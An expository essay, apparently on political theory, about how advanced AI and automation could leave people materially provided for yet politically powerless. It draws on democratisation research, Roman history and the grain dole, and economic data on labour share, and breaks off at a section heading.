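# Material abundance as a route to political disempowerment under advanced AI

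## What gives citizens power over those who govern them

Political disempowerment through material abundance is the possibility that people could be well fed, housed and entertained and still lose all say over their government. The worry is old, and the Roman poet Juvenal called it "bread and circuses". It has come back in discussions of advanced AI because machines that did most of the work could keep everyone comfortable while rulers and owners stopped needing anyone's cooperation. How serious that would be depends on why people with power have ever taken notice of people without it.

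Leverage means the ability to make rulers or owners worse off by withholding something they need or credibly threatening disorder. Provision means goods, services or money that people receive without working for them, such as a food ration or a monthly payment. A population is politically disempowered when it loses the ability to choose, remove or constrain those who govern it, whatever its living standard.

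Poverty and political powerlessness can each occur without the other. Many English farm labourers who got the vote in 1884 were very poor, but they could help vote out a government. A citizen of a Gulf oil monarchy today may have a good house and a secure income, but no means of removing the ruler who pays for them. Pensioners in a democracy live at least partly on state support, and politicians are notoriously afraid of them. Receiving support therefore reveals little about people's political power. It matters more whether they could do anything about it if those providing the support decided to stop.

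### Where leverage comes from

The most familiar source of citizens' power is their work, because people whose labour an owner or a state depends on can stop working. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) recount in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that strikes and demonstrations came before Sweden's suffrage reform of 1909, and that in November 1918 labour protests grew so large that the Conservatives and the upper classes feared a revolution and gave way. Workers can also have leverage without striking. By the late nineteenth century, British and American employers needed educated workers, and *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of explanations for the rise of democracy, counts this among the reasons schooling for everyone began to appeal to people in power. Von Knebel reasonably cautions that the gains from schooling took decades to arrive and spread so widely that no single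 factory owner had much reason to pay for it.

Taxes give citizens power in a similar way. A state that depends on taxes must either keep its people willing to pay or spend heavily on forcing them. Charles I of England ruled without Parliament for eleven years, until a war with Scotland in 1640 left him needing money that only Parliament could properly grant. Parliament used his need for money to limit his powers.

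Rulers also need soldiers to fight wars. Von Knebel notes that most of Europe's universal suffrage laws passed around major wars, and leaders found it easier to raise mass armies when they extended political rights at the same time. Once enlisted, soldiers can still refuse to obey. In Germany in 1918–19, with army units in revolt and the economy collapsing, the old elite accepted a democratic republic as the option that would hurt them least.

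Votes let people make a ruler worse off on a known date, without striking or rioting. Britain's Conservatives passed the Reform Act of 1867, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million, and lost the election of 1868. But people also need the power to defend their vote. After the American Civil War, the former slaves of the South gained the vote, and the region's white elite undid most of its effect through intimidation, violence and eventually disenfranchisement. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its scientific background to that year's economics prize, uses this case to explain Acemoglu and Robinson's distinction between *de jure* power, which comes from formal institutions, and *de facto* power, which a group can have regardless of the law.

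Citizens can threaten riot or revolt without any institution. Crowds rioted in Hyde Park in London in July 1866, and Acemoglu and Robinson treat the riots as the most immediate trigger of the reform that followed a year later. Rulers facing such unrest fear the number of people who take part, so a peaceful movement may frighten them more than a violent one because more people will join it. The Nobel Prize organisation makes this point in *Popular information* (2024), its plain-language account of the same research.

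Citizens' power depends on their being able to organise, because an employer can replace a lone striker and the police can arrest a lone rioter. In the early 1830s the Birmingham Political Union, an association that campaigned for parliamentary reform, helped turn scattered discontent into public meetings, while supporters and opponents of reform sent thousands of petitions to the House of Commons.

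Work, taxes and military service give people leverage only while rulers need those things. A crowd in the street has some leverage even over a ruler who needs nothing from it, if he cannot easily disperse it. The difference between these two kinds of leverage is easy to miss in history because, for most of the past two centuries, the same people were workers, taxpayers, conscripts and potential rioters.

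### Why rulers shared power instead of paying people off

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that rich elites facing unrest gave the poor majority the vote because nobody believed their promises of money. Bread, pensions or higher wages would seem an easier concession for the rich, since the vote lets the poor tax them indefinitely.

Their model has a rich elite, which rules, and a poor majority. The poor have a real opportunity to revolt only in some periods, such as during a slump or after a lost war. When an opportunity comes, the elite moves first. It can extend the vote, which the model treats as permanent, or keep power and pay the poor out of income taxes. The poor then decide whether to revolt. A revolt takes everything from the elite but destroys part of the country's wealth. If the elite keeps power, the payments stop once the opportunity passes.

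The poor can foresee that a ruler who promises ten years of benefits while the crowd is outside will have no reason to pay once it has gone home. Economists call this a commitment problem. In the model, giving the poor the vote solves it because the people who will receive future benefits then decide on them. Paine, in a paper on why autocrats share power, finds that the standard models all assume a ruler would rather buy off a threat with temporary concessions, such as subsidies or higher public-sector wages, than change political institutions.

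The bargain fits on one line. Let *p* be the chance that a revolt would succeed, *G* what the population would gain from success, and *C* what the attempt would cost. Rulers who want to prevent a revolt must offer something worth at least

*p* × *G* − *C*.

This simplifies Acemoglu and Robinson's condition. In their 2000 model, a revolt always succeeds, so *p* is 1, and the cost of a revolt is the wealth it destroys.

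As a hypothetical example, suppose a successful revolt would bring each household $100,000 over the next ten years. The chance of success is 30 percent, and the attempt costs each household $10,000 in lost wages, damage and danger. To prevent a revolt, the rulers must offer each household 0.3 × $100,000 − $10,000 = $20,000. If they can afford $4,000 a year per household, a promise to pay for ten years would be worth $40,000, twice what is needed, provided households could rely on it.

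But the rulers pay only in years when there is a real threat of revolt. If the chance of that in any later year is *q*, a household can expect 4 now and 4 × *q* in each of the nine years after, or 4 + 36*q* in total. If *q* is one in ten, the total is 7.6, well short of the 20 a household can expect from revolt. With the vote, people can set the payment themselves every year and receive the full 40, so the elite gives them the vote to prevent a revolt.

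Now let the threat return in eight years out of ten. The payments are worth 32.8, and the rulers can keep power and simply go on paying. In this example the switch comes where *q* is about 0.44. Acemoglu and Robinson derive a threshold of the same kind, and an odd conclusion follows from it: a people that is organised enough to be a constant threat is *less* likely to get the vote, because its rulers' promises are believable. (The formal proposition needed repair. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018), in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction*, revised it, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on the revision.)

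They think this explains Germany. In the late nineteenth century it had the largest left-wing party in Europe and a strong labour movement, but in the 1880s it got Bismarck's welfare state instead of real parliamentary control. Men over 25 could vote, but parliament could not appoint ministers, and landlords controlled the rural vote. German workers' leverage won them welfare, but nothing in the arrangement would have protected that welfare if they had lost their leverage.

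With the same invented numbers, if the chance of a successful revolt falls from 30 percent to 10, the rulers need to offer nothing, since 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0. If the chance stays at 30 percent but people already live so well that a successful revolt would gain them only 30, the rulers again need to offer nothing, since 0.3 × 30 − 10 = −1. People stay quiet in both cases, so an observer could easily mistake a population with little chance of winning for one with little to gain.

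Acemoglu and Robinson offer South Korea and Taiwan as possible examples of societies whose people had little to gain from political change. Facing a communist threat, South Korea redistributed half of its agricultural land in its 1949 reform, and Taiwan redistributed about a quarter between 1949 and 1953. Both societies were relatively equal afterwards, and neither became a democracy until much later. On this account, a fair distribution of wealth can delay democracy by removing the anger that would have forced it, though it did not prevent democracy permanently in either country.

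The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences works through a simple version of the model in which the elite and ordinary people can make a binding deal. The elite then never gives up power, however little a revolution would cost, because it can buy peace for less than democracy would cost it. Ordinary people end up better off than they would be after a revolution, but worse off than they would be with the vote. This is a problem for the hope that guaranteed benefits will lead to political rights, because in the model people get the vote only when rulers cannot make guarantees.

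### How well the model fits, and what it leaves out

Britain's Reform Act of 1832 is the theory's leading example, but the evidence from it is mixed. Acemoglu and Robinson quote the prime minister, Earl Grey, as saying that he was reforming to prevent the necessity of revolution. Osborne (2017), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, checked the parliamentary record and found that they had combined remarks from two occasions and misdated the important one, which comes from Grey's first speech as prime minister in November 1830. He also argues that by "revolution" Grey meant a wholesale change to the electoral system, such as universal suffrage, and not a rebellion. This fits the rest of the passage, where Grey contrasts revolution with reform. On this reading, the quotation no longer supports the theory, but the other evidence for the theory is unaffected.

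Aidt and Franck (2019) ran a more systematic test in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, which studies the vote of March 1831 in which the reform bill survived its second reading by 302 to 301. They compared members of Parliament according to the violent unrest, peaceful meetings and petitions in the places that had elected them, and according to what each member stood to gain or lose. Violence in towns had some influence on how members voted, but violence in the countryside had none. Petitions and peaceful agitation mattered more than fear. With a majority of one, any of these influences could have been decisive. The comparison would not detect a general fear of revolution felt equally by members from quiet and violent places. Still, the finding suggests that in 1831 organised opinion had much of the effect that the theory attributes to the threat of force.

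Scholars looking across many countries disagree about whether rulers chose to concede at all. Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by Mistake*, examined the democratisations since 1800 and concluded that deliberate choice might help to explain up to a third of them, while in the rest rulers blundered as they tried to prevent democracy. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences objects that he defines mistakes extremely broadly, including cases where rulers merely could have been better informed. It also points out that in Treisman's own account popular mobilisation preceded at least three-quarters of 270 episodes of democratisation. Von Knebel doubts that fear of overthrow was the main force behind modern democracy and puts more weight on armies and skilled labour. The dispute is mostly over how rulers reasoned and which kind of leverage moved them. Hardly anyone in it thinks that democracy usually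 came to populations that had no leverage and were doing nothing.

The model leaves out a good deal, some of it on purpose. It treats each side as a single player, which ignores the difficulty of getting people to act together, though in practice that difficulty may decide the outcome. The early versions also leave out repression, which Acemoglu and Robinson added in their 2006 book. There, an elite can also fight, and will do so if it would lose less by fighting than by giving way. The models also assume that reform calms people down. Finkel and Gehlbach counter this with Tocqueville's remark that a bad government is usually in most danger when it begins to reform.

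The 2000 model includes law only as an assumption that once people have the vote, nobody can take it back. France fits this assumption poorly. It introduced universal male suffrage after the 1848 revolution, but new restrictions in 1850 took the vote away from 2.8 million men, and a coup followed in 1851. Where voting rights have lasted, courts, parties and habits of obeying rules have presumably helped, but the model accounts for them only through its assumption.

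The largest omission is people's beliefs about what is right. Acemoglu and Robinson concede that British women got the vote mostly because attitudes to women had changed, since the suffragettes' campaign, which included bombings, never seriously threatened revolution. They reply that the rich lost little by giving women the vote, so the elite had no strong reason to resist. They reject ideas as the explanation for poor men getting the vote because the timing doesn't fit. The writings of Rousseau and Paine had spread through Europe by the early nineteenth century, but Sweden and Germany did not become full democracies until the end of the First World War. This is a fair argument against ideas as the main cause but a weaker one against ideas as a contributing cause, and a theory based on threats alone has trouble explaining why women, half of the adult population, got the vote. Convictions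 can also enter the calculation directly, because if people value governing themselves for its own sake, *G* stays large even when everyone has enough to eat.

### Rome from republic to one-man rule

Most people who say that comfort can lead a people to lose its freedom have Rome in mind. According to tradition, the Romans drove out their last king in 509 BC and set up a republic. Magistrates served for a year at a time, and the highest were the two consuls, who commanded armies. The Senate, a council made up mostly of former magistrates, had great influence over money and foreign policy. But the popular assemblies, in which adult male citizens voted in person at Rome, passed laws and elected magistrates. Citizens voted in blocks, and in the assembly that chose the consuls, the blocks of the rich counted for far more than those of the poor.

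The plebs were Rome's ordinary citizens, as distinct from the senators and the wealthy equestrians below them. Their own officers, the tribunes, could propose laws and veto the acts of other magistrates. Roman writers traced the tribunes to a kind of military strike in 494 BC, when plebeian soldiers supposedly withdrew to a hill near the city and refused to return until they had won representatives. Much of that story may be legend. A better-attested case dates from 91 BC, when Italian allies who fought in Rome's wars without citizenship rebelled. Rome began granting them citizenship the following year.

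In 133 BC a group of senators and their followers killed the tribune Tiberius Gracchus in a struggle that had begun over land reform, and political violence became common in the Roman Republic afterwards. Generals came to command armies of poor men who looked to them for land and rewards. Sulla marched on Rome with such an army in 88 BC. Julius Caesar began another civil war in 49 BC and made himself dictator, and a group of senators killed him in 44 BC. More wars followed, until Caesar's heir Octavian defeated his last rival, Mark Antony, at Actium in 31 BC.

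In 27 BC the Senate gave Octavian the name Augustus, and historians usually date the rule of the emperors from that year. He left the consuls, the Senate and the assemblies in place, kept command of most of the army, and ruled until his death in AD 14.

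## How advanced AI could provide for people and stop needing them

Augustus depended on Rome's voters less than any consul before him, but he still needed farmers to grow grain, provincials to pay taxes and soldiers to keep him in power. The argument about AI concerns rulers and owners who could do without all of them. It has four links:

1. AI and robots replace people as workers, sources of tax revenue and soldiers. This assumes something close to full automation, meaning that machines can do nearly all economically and militarily necessary work more cheaply than people.
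2. People still receive what they need, because supporting them has become cheap. This assumes that whoever controls the machines' output wants to share it, or has to.
3. The recipients accept the arrangement. This assumes that they value comfort more than a say in government, or don't notice what they are losing.
4. If they do object, they have nothing to withhold and cannot win by force. This assumes that strikes no longer hurt anyone powerful, that machines can control a crowd, and that elections and courts no longer constrain those in charge.

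If AI replaced people and they could not resist, that would be enough to disempower them politically. This could happen without conflict if providing for people were cheap and they accepted the arrangement.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. It argues that modern economies and states serve people fairly well both because people deliberately steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because neither can run without human labour and judgement. People easily overlook how much influence they get from being necessary, because nobody has ever lived without it. They could lose that influence without anyone planning it, since a company that replaces its staff or a government that automates an office may only be trying to keep up with competitors.

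Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay well off, or even get richer, while their share of economic influence shrinks. They might live on investments, a universal basic income (a regular cash payment from the state to everyone) or other state payments. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich, for example because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Political disempowerment could also be relative or absolute. In the relative case, citizens might enjoy low crime and efficient services and still hold elections, while losing influence over what the state does.

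Relative disempowerment in the economy need not lead to political disempowerment. In principle, people could earn almost nothing from work and still elect a parliament that taxes the machines' owners. Much of the argument is about whether such a parliament could last.

### Work, taxes and military service

A strike costs an employer the value of the lost work or the extra cost of replacing the strikers, whichever is lower. Suppose a worker earns $200 a day and a machine could do the same job for $220. Once the machine is running, a strike costs the employer only $20 a day, however vital the job is. Workers can therefore lose most of their leverage while they still have their jobs, before machines become cheaper than human labor.

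In *The AI curse* (2026), Holmes, a law professor at New York University, thinks AI could destroy the democratic bargain even if ordinary people remain useful, as long as it makes elites less dependent on them. Elites' dependence on ordinary people began to decline before AI. Professionals, contractors and drones now do much of the fighting that once required mass armies, and earlier automation left many workers insecure.

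A government funded by taxes on people's earnings has a reason to keep them educated, healthy and productive. If AI companies produced most of the wealth, the government would depend more on their profits and less on its citizens' skills. Kulveit et al. and Holmes both compare such a government to a rentier state, which gets most of its revenue from a resource such as oil. The leverage that comes from paying taxes would presumably pass from citizens to the AI companies, since a government that relies on a few companies for revenue has to listen to them.

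Full employment might not prevent political disempowerment. In *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, Borretti considers a future in which machines take today's jobs and people find new ones. Borretti draws on Alex Imas, who expects employment to move towards work where human presence is part of what the customer buys, such as care, teaching, hospitality and live performance. These jobs could be pleasant and well paid. But the factories, lorries and armies would keep running even if all the podcasters, personal chefs and craft brewers went on strike.

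That is less convincing for some of the other jobs Imas has in mind, such as nursing and childcare. A nurses' strike would be serious wherever patients insisted on human nurses. But most of the harm would fall on other ordinary people, so the strike would influence a government only if that government still had to care about them.

Borretti condenses the argument into a formula. A group has a say in how its state is run if, and only if, it has

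(violence *or* work) *and* coordination.

Medieval peasants grew all the food, but they were poor, scattered and mostly illiterate, so they could rarely act together. Industrial workers did vital work and could organise. Soviet workers were literate and did vital work too, but Borretti thinks surveillance and censorship kept them from coordinating. After full automation, people might be able to communicate freely but have no vital work to withhold.

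One objection is that rich countries have been moving from manufacturing into services for decades without becoming more authoritarian. Borretti replies that the material part of an economy stays vital however small it gets. Services make up about 80 percent of the French economy, and strikes in the rest can still paralyse the country. On this view, office workers benefit from the leverage of lorry drivers and dockers. Borretti is uneasy with this reply because it is hard to test. If it is right, democracy could look healthy until machines take over the last of the material work, and by then the evidence would come too late to be much use.

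People might also keep an advantage over machines at some tasks. Borretti thinks AI might stay strong where results are easy to measure and weak at more abstract work. People and machines would then still depend on each other, which would leave people with real leverage.

According to a different argument, based on comparative advantage, people can find work even if machines are better at everything, because machine time is limited and its owners will use it where it earns most. If an hour of computing earns $1,000 designing drugs and $20 answering letters, its owner gains by paying a person to answer the letters. But the owner would not pay that person more than the price of extra computing to do the same work, and a strike could not cost the owner more than that either. Comparative advantage may therefore preserve jobs but not much leverage, and the jobs could pay very little.

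### How far replacement has gone

The labour share, which is the part of output or income that goes to workers as pay and benefits, gives a rough idea of how much American employers still rely on paid work. For businesses outside farming, it stayed between about 60 and 65 percent from the Second World War until early this century, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). It has since reached a record low, as reported in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*.

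A broader measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of all income earned in the country, has also fallen. Fortune (2026) reported that it fell from 58 percent in 1980 to 51.4 percent in the third quarter of 2025. A year later it was 49.6 percent, so about a fifth of the fall since 1980 came in the last year. According to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), 2026 is on track to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929.

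Most of the decline came before AI could have caused it. GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalisation among the causes. Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, said in November 2026 that there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers so far, and he saw some evidence that AI was adding jobs. However, Scheid (2026), writing for S&P Global, credits AI with part of the recent rise in productivity, which has outpaced pay.

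ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, thinks the worry about workers' share comes partly from misreading the national accounts. These treat homeowners as if they paid rent to themselves, and count that rent as income. Rental income rose 92 percent between early 2015 and early 2026, while wages and salaries rose 68 percent. This helps explain the fall in the broader measure, but not the fall in the Bureau's figure, which excludes owner-occupied homes.

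Workers still receive about half of American income, so by this measure full automation is a long way off. Kulveit and colleagues wrote in 2025 that labour's share had stayed remarkably stable at around 60 percent for over a century, but that no longer fits the official figures. Labour's share can fall without pay falling, if profits grow faster. The early stages of relative disempowerment would probably look like this, but so would several decades of weaker unions without AI.

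The labour share is also a poor measure of workers' leverage. Dockworkers earn a tiny part of a country's income but can close its ports. If machines replaced them, the labour share would hardly change, but other workers would lose some of the protection that Borretti thinks they get from strikes in vital industries.

### Why supporting everyone could become cheap

Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70 percent of US output. Call total output 100 and consumption 70. If AI raised output tenfold, to 1,000, the same goods and services would take 70 out of 1,000, or 7 percent. More generally, if output grows by a factor of *g* and living standards rise by a factor of *s*, consumption takes

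70 percent × *s* ÷ *g*.

If an economy produces 100 units today and spends 70 on people's living standards, 30 are left for other things. If output grew tenfold, tripling everyone's living standard would take 210 units, or 21 percent of the total, and whoever controlled the rest would have 790 to spend on other things.

How soon this could happen depends on how fast the economy grows. At 3 percent a year, output takes about 78 years to grow tenfold. At 30 percent a year, which no large economy has sustained, it would take about nine years.

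This calculation assumes that the things people consume do not become much more expensive relative to everything else. Suppose that 20 of the original 70 goes on things that need a lot of land and energy, such as housing, and that demand from AI makes these five times as expensive. The old living standard now costs 50 + 100 = 150, or 15 percent of the new output. A government that controlled the output could still easily afford this. But a household whose savings or fixed payment used to cover its needs could now buy less than half of them. Whether people were comfortable or destitute could therefore depend on whether anyone chose to support them.

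Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) are more optimistic in *Life after work*. They founded Mechanize, a company that wants to bring about full automation as soon as possible. They expect wages to collapse, perhaps below what a person needs to live on, but most people to become far richer. They call a tenfold rise in output a very conservative estimate. If US tax revenue rose in proportion, they calculate, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

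The sum is plausible. With roughly 270 million American adults, the payments would come to about $40 trillion a year. That is more than the US economy produces today, but only about 12 percent of an economy ten times the size. The difficulty is the assumption about taxes. Most federal revenue now comes from taxes on personal incomes and payrolls, and in this scenario wages would have collapsed. Congress would instead have to tax the owners of AI, who might resist.

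### Why cheapness is not a motive

Being able to pay for something does not give anyone a reason to do so. The world has grown enough food for everyone for decades, yet hundreds of millions of people still go hungry.

Low cost matters when a provider already has some reason to give. An owner who would never give half of a fortune to strangers might give 7 percent out of mild goodwill or to avoid trouble. But 7 percent of the larger economy is still 70 units of real goods and services, which a government could instead use for computing or weapons. A government with mild goodwill might still choose those uses if it feared a rival that was doing the same.

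Another common reply is that companies need customers, so the owners of AI would have to keep people supplied with money. Holmes recalls Henry Ford's five-dollar daily wage as a recognition that mass production needed mass consumption. But Ford needed workers as well as buyers. Suppose the owners of a fully automated economy pay $100 in tax, the state gives the $100 to households, and the households spend it on the owners' products. The owners get their $100 back but have given away the goods. Any single company would benefit from customers funded by other companies' taxes, but the owners as a group would be better off keeping the goods or using the machines to make something they wanted themselves. This would be different in a slump, when factories stand idle. Holmes also points out that an automated economy could sell its goods through exports and government purchases.

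People often confuse the prediction that rulers who no longer need people will neglect them with the prediction that such rulers will provide for people but ignore their wishes. Even Kulveit and colleagues blur the two at one point. They describe absolute disempowerment as a state in which people can't meet their basic needs, but they compare humans in that state to cattle on an industrial farm, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence". Cattle that are fed and housed fit the second prediction better, at least until they are slaughtered.

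Advanced AI could lead governments to neglect people by reducing the return on public spending. Schools and hospitals pay for themselves partly by producing skilled, healthy workers who pay taxes. If machines do the work, most of that return disappears, and a government that kept funding these services could fall behind one that cut back.

Barnett and colleagues argue from precedent that people would be provided for after full automation. Public social spending in developed countries rose from single digits as a percentage of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 percent in the twenty-first, and much of it goes to people who are not working. Children stopped working and went to school once machines had made families rich enough to do without children's wages. In Qatar, migrants make up about 94 percent of the workforce, and citizens can retire at 50 on generous pensions.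 Barnett and colleagues compare humanity after full automation to the Qatari citizens, and robots to the migrants.

Children, Qatar's citizens, and citizens of democracies with growing social spending are all provided for, but only the last group is also politically powerful. Children do not vote, and they depend on adults who mostly love them. Qatar's citizens live under a monarch they cannot remove.

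The two predictions also differ in how powerful the machines must be. Hungry people have little to lose and much to gain from revolt, so a ruler can safely neglect them only if a revolt would almost certainly fail. A ruler with weaker machines would have more reason to keep people comfortable. Generous provision could therefore be a sign that people still have some leverage, though it could equally come from goodwill, habit or law.

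### Whether people would accept it

Holmes worries about what would happen to rights in a society where most people live on a stipend from wealth they neither own nor govern. People could once defend their rights by withholding labour, taxes, military service or votes from someone who needed them. When nobody needs these things any more, Holmes writes, rights "become favors" rather than vanishing. The payments might arrive every month for years, and the only visible change might be that people had become more careful about whom they offended.

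A person who loses a state stipend when there are no jobs can't replace that income the way a worker today can look for another employer. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if governments became the main distributors of AI wealth, citizens would lose economic influence over the state, and the state would gain leverage over them. Officials could deter protest with few arrests by threatening to stop payments to anyone seen at a demonstration. State provision would leave people with less to gain from revolt, but dependence on it would also give them more to lose, so people who seem content may be partly afraid.

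Under relative disempowerment, people might also fail to notice the shift in power, because the economy would be growing and they would appear prosperous, without the usual signs of trouble such as falling incomes and failing services. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to supply companionship, advice and entertainment in quantities that people can't, which could make the arrangement even more attractive.

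People who accept machines taking over work and policing could lose the means to resist later. If they objected after five years, they would still have jobs to leave and taxes to withhold. If they were content for 20 years while machines took over and only then changed their minds, it could be too late, and the arrangement would last without their support.

A backlash against the rapid building of AI infrastructure helped decide the US midterm elections of November 2026, according to Reuters. Voters can therefore still punish politicians over AI. The elections are weaker evidence of how people would vote if they had a guaranteed income, since few voters have yet received anything in return for the building.

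### Police and soldiers who cannot refuse

Rulers have always needed people to use force on their behalf. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways this protects the public. A government can't treat its police and soldiers too badly, or harm the families and neighbourhoods they come from, without risking a coup. Individuals can also refuse orders, as German soldiers and sailors did in 1918.

Automation would weaken both protections. Machines would have no relatives in the crowd to make them hold back, and AI could help a government spot unrest early and stop it before it spread. Past surveillance states needed enormous numbers of informants and officials to read letters and listen to calls. Borretti argues that cheap AI could let a state in effect assign a highly capable intelligence analyst to every citizen. That would make it hard to organise a protest, and Borretti expects armed drones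 to beat people with rifles if it came to fighting. On Borretti's formula, people would then have lost work, violence and coordination as sources of power. Previously, having any one of these might have given them some hope of recovering the others.

People would still have to command, maintain and supply the machines, so human leverage would not disappear at once, but far fewer people would hold it. A dictator who now needs the obedience of 100,000 soldiers might need that of a few hundred engineers and officers, who would be far easier to reward and watch. Developers could perhaps build machines that would not fire on a peaceful crowd. This would restore some of the protection that soldiers' consciences used to provide, but only if a government could not quietly retrain the machines or buy others.

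This part of the argument depends on machines being reliable as well as powerful. A government whose drones failed, or whose rivals could hack them, would want human soldiers in reserve and would have to keep those soldiers loyal.

### Votes, habit and local permission

Barnett and colleagues rely on democracy to spread the wealth. They argue that the rich would have abolished progressive taxes and large welfare programmes if they could, yet both survive in most rich countries. They also cite research finding that campaign spending has only small effects on how people vote. This is reasonable evidence that the wealthy don't always get their way. But it all comes from societies in which governments and employers also needed workers and taxpayers, so it can't show what votes would achieve on their own.

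Pensioners are the closest thing to a test of the claim that political power requires violence or work. Most have no job, and few governments expect them to riot, yet they do well out of politics, and Borretti calls the older generation the most powerful group in every Western country. Borretti argues that the people who do have the jobs and the guns keep the system going because they want to avoid chaos. Workers also have reason to support pensioners because they have parents and expect to retire themselves. After full automation, there would no longer be a majority of workers to support them.

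Somebody also has to enforce the result of a vote. A president who lost an election today and refused to leave would need thousands of officials, police and soldiers to cooperate, and many would refuse. If machines did those jobs, the outcome would depend on whose orders they followed. A constitution could require them to obey the courts, but a court can't inspect a machine's programming without help from experts and perhaps from other machines. Kulveit and colleagues expect a less dramatic decline, in which elections continue but politicians rely on AI systems to advise them, draft the laws and carry them out, until neither voters nor politicians have much control.

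Borretti lists reasons why the feared outcome might never arrive and ranks institutional inertia as the most likely, since everyone with any power might prefer to keep the existing system running, perhaps long enough to get through the dangerous period. Institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. Britain's House of Lords kept its veto over most legislation until 1911, long after land had stopped being the main source of the country's wealth. But the peers lost the veto within about two years of using it against a government's budget, which suggests that formal power with little economic power behind it may last longest when nobody has a strong reason to challenge it.

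For now, automation has also increased some of the leverage people have, because data centres need land, water, electricity and local permission. Holmes cites a March Gallup survey in which 71 percent of Americans opposed building a data centre in their area, including 48 percent who were strongly opposed. Their reasons include higher electricity bills, threats to the water supply and the small number of permanent jobs.

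Holmes warns that permission gives people leverage only while companies have to ask for it. A determined government could force owners to sell their land, override local planning rules or take emergency control of the electricity grid. A company can also build somewhere else, so one county's refusal matters little unless many others refuse too. Permission is also hard to take back. Workers can strike again next year, but a county that has approved a data centre has much less to bargain with once it is running.

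Holmes therefore wants citizens to demand a public claim on the gains from automation while companies still need their agreement. The claim would work through taxes and democratic control of the infrastructure that AI runs on, and would go further than a lower electricity bill or the right to say no.

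## The Roman grain dole: who received it, how much, and who controlled it

Roman citizens won a public claim on their empire's income, the kind of claim Holmes wants, while politicians still needed their votes. In 123 BC the tribune Gaius Gracchus proposed that the state sell grain every month to citizens at Rome for a low fixed price, and the assembly passed the law. Historians call the city's food supply, and this monthly distribution in particular, the *annona*. The distribution lasted more than 500 years with one interruption, and for most of that time citizens had lost the right to vote on it.

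### From cheap grain to free grain

Roman officials had tried to steady grain prices long before Gracchus (Devereaux, in the history blog *Collections*), but help in a bad year depended on who held office. *The Background to the Grain Law of Gaius Gracchus* (Garnsey and Rathbone, 1985) describes a shortage in about 129 BC, when an official named Metellus arranged shipments from Thessaly in northern Greece. He could do so only because Thessaly had a surplus, he had contacts there, and private shippers were available.

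Gracchus replaced such improvisation with regular grain sales and had the state build granaries. The price was 6⅓ asses (small bronze coins) per modius (about 8.7 litres, or roughly 7 kilograms of wheat). The ration was probably already five modii a month, which would have cost 31⅔ asses. Garnsey and Rathbone suspect that officials rounded this up to two silver denarii, which were worth 32 asses. They stress that this was not yet a dole, since people had to pay and the very poor still depended on the charity of the very rich.

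Politicians fought over the scheme for the next two generations. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Julius Caesar and the Fall of the Roman Republic* (2016) lists the main changes. A law of the 90s BC may have reduced the number of recipients. Sulla, as dictator, abolished the distributions in 81–80 BC, and the consuls of 73 BC restored them for a limited number of people. According to Cicero, 198,000 modii of grain were needed each month at about that time, enough for some 40,000 recipients. The historian Sallust has a tribune of 73 BC complain in a speech that the new law valued everyone's liberty at five modii, about a prisoner's ration.

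Cato, a leading conservative, increased the number of recipients in 62 BC, and in 58 BC the tribune Clodius made the grain free. Cicero complained that giving up the charge of 6⅓ asses cost the state almost a fifth of its revenue. He was not a neutral witness, since Clodius had driven him into exile that same year.

By the time Julius Caesar was dictator, 320,000 people were receiving free grain. According to Suetonius's second-century AD biography, *The Life of Julius Caesar*, Caesar had landlords help with a street-by-street count and cut the list to 150,000. After that, senior magistrates called praetors added new people each year, only to replace recipients who had died. Augustus raised the number to about 200,000, where it stayed.

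The ration remained plain wheat for roughly two more centuries. Recipients had to grind it themselves or take it to a baker, who kept part of it as payment. In the third century AD, the emperor Septimius Severus added olive oil, and Aurelian, who ruled from 270 to 275, ordered distributions of pork and wine. Bread also replaced the grain. In *Tessera Frumentaria*, a study of how the distributions worked, Virlouvet (1995) concludes that this probably happened under Aurelian, though some historians date it to Severus's reign. Recipients then collected bread daily instead of grain monthly.

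### Who was on the list

Under Gracchus's law, a citizen did not have to be poor to receive grain. Cicero reports that Piso, the senator who had led the opposition to the law, came to collect his share after it passed. Piso explained that the state was giving away his property, so he might as well get some of it back.

Slaves, foreigners and citizens who lived in Italy outside Rome received no grain, regardless of need. Most women had no ration of their own and ate from that of a husband, father or son. Freed slaves who had become citizens probably qualified. Much of this is inference from later practice, because no account of the law survives from Gracchus's own time.

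Historians are also unsure whether the ration went to individuals or households. Garnsey and Rathbone report the inference that any male citizen could claim it from the age of 14. Devereaux thinks it more likely that each legally independent head of household got one ration, since the list never grew much beyond 320,000 in a city of nearly a million. But that was almost one resident in three, which seems a lot of citizen households for a city with so many slaves and foreigners. The two rules may have admitted much the same people, because a Roman man usually became legally independent when his father died, and many fathers died young. A father living with two grown sons, though, would have had one ration for the household under Devereaux's rule and three under the other.

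Caesar cut 170,000 people from the list, and from then on even a citizen who met every condition could have to wait for a recipient to die before getting a place. By Augustus's time, about a fifth of the city's population received grain.

Building on earlier work by Denis van Berchem, Virlouvet describes the recipients of the grain dole as fairly ordinary citizens who worked in the city to feed their families and used the grain as a supplement. Ancient writers often portrayed them as idle beggars, but Virlouvet warns that these writers belonged to a small elite that thought of nearly everyone outside its own circle as poor.

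### How far the ration went

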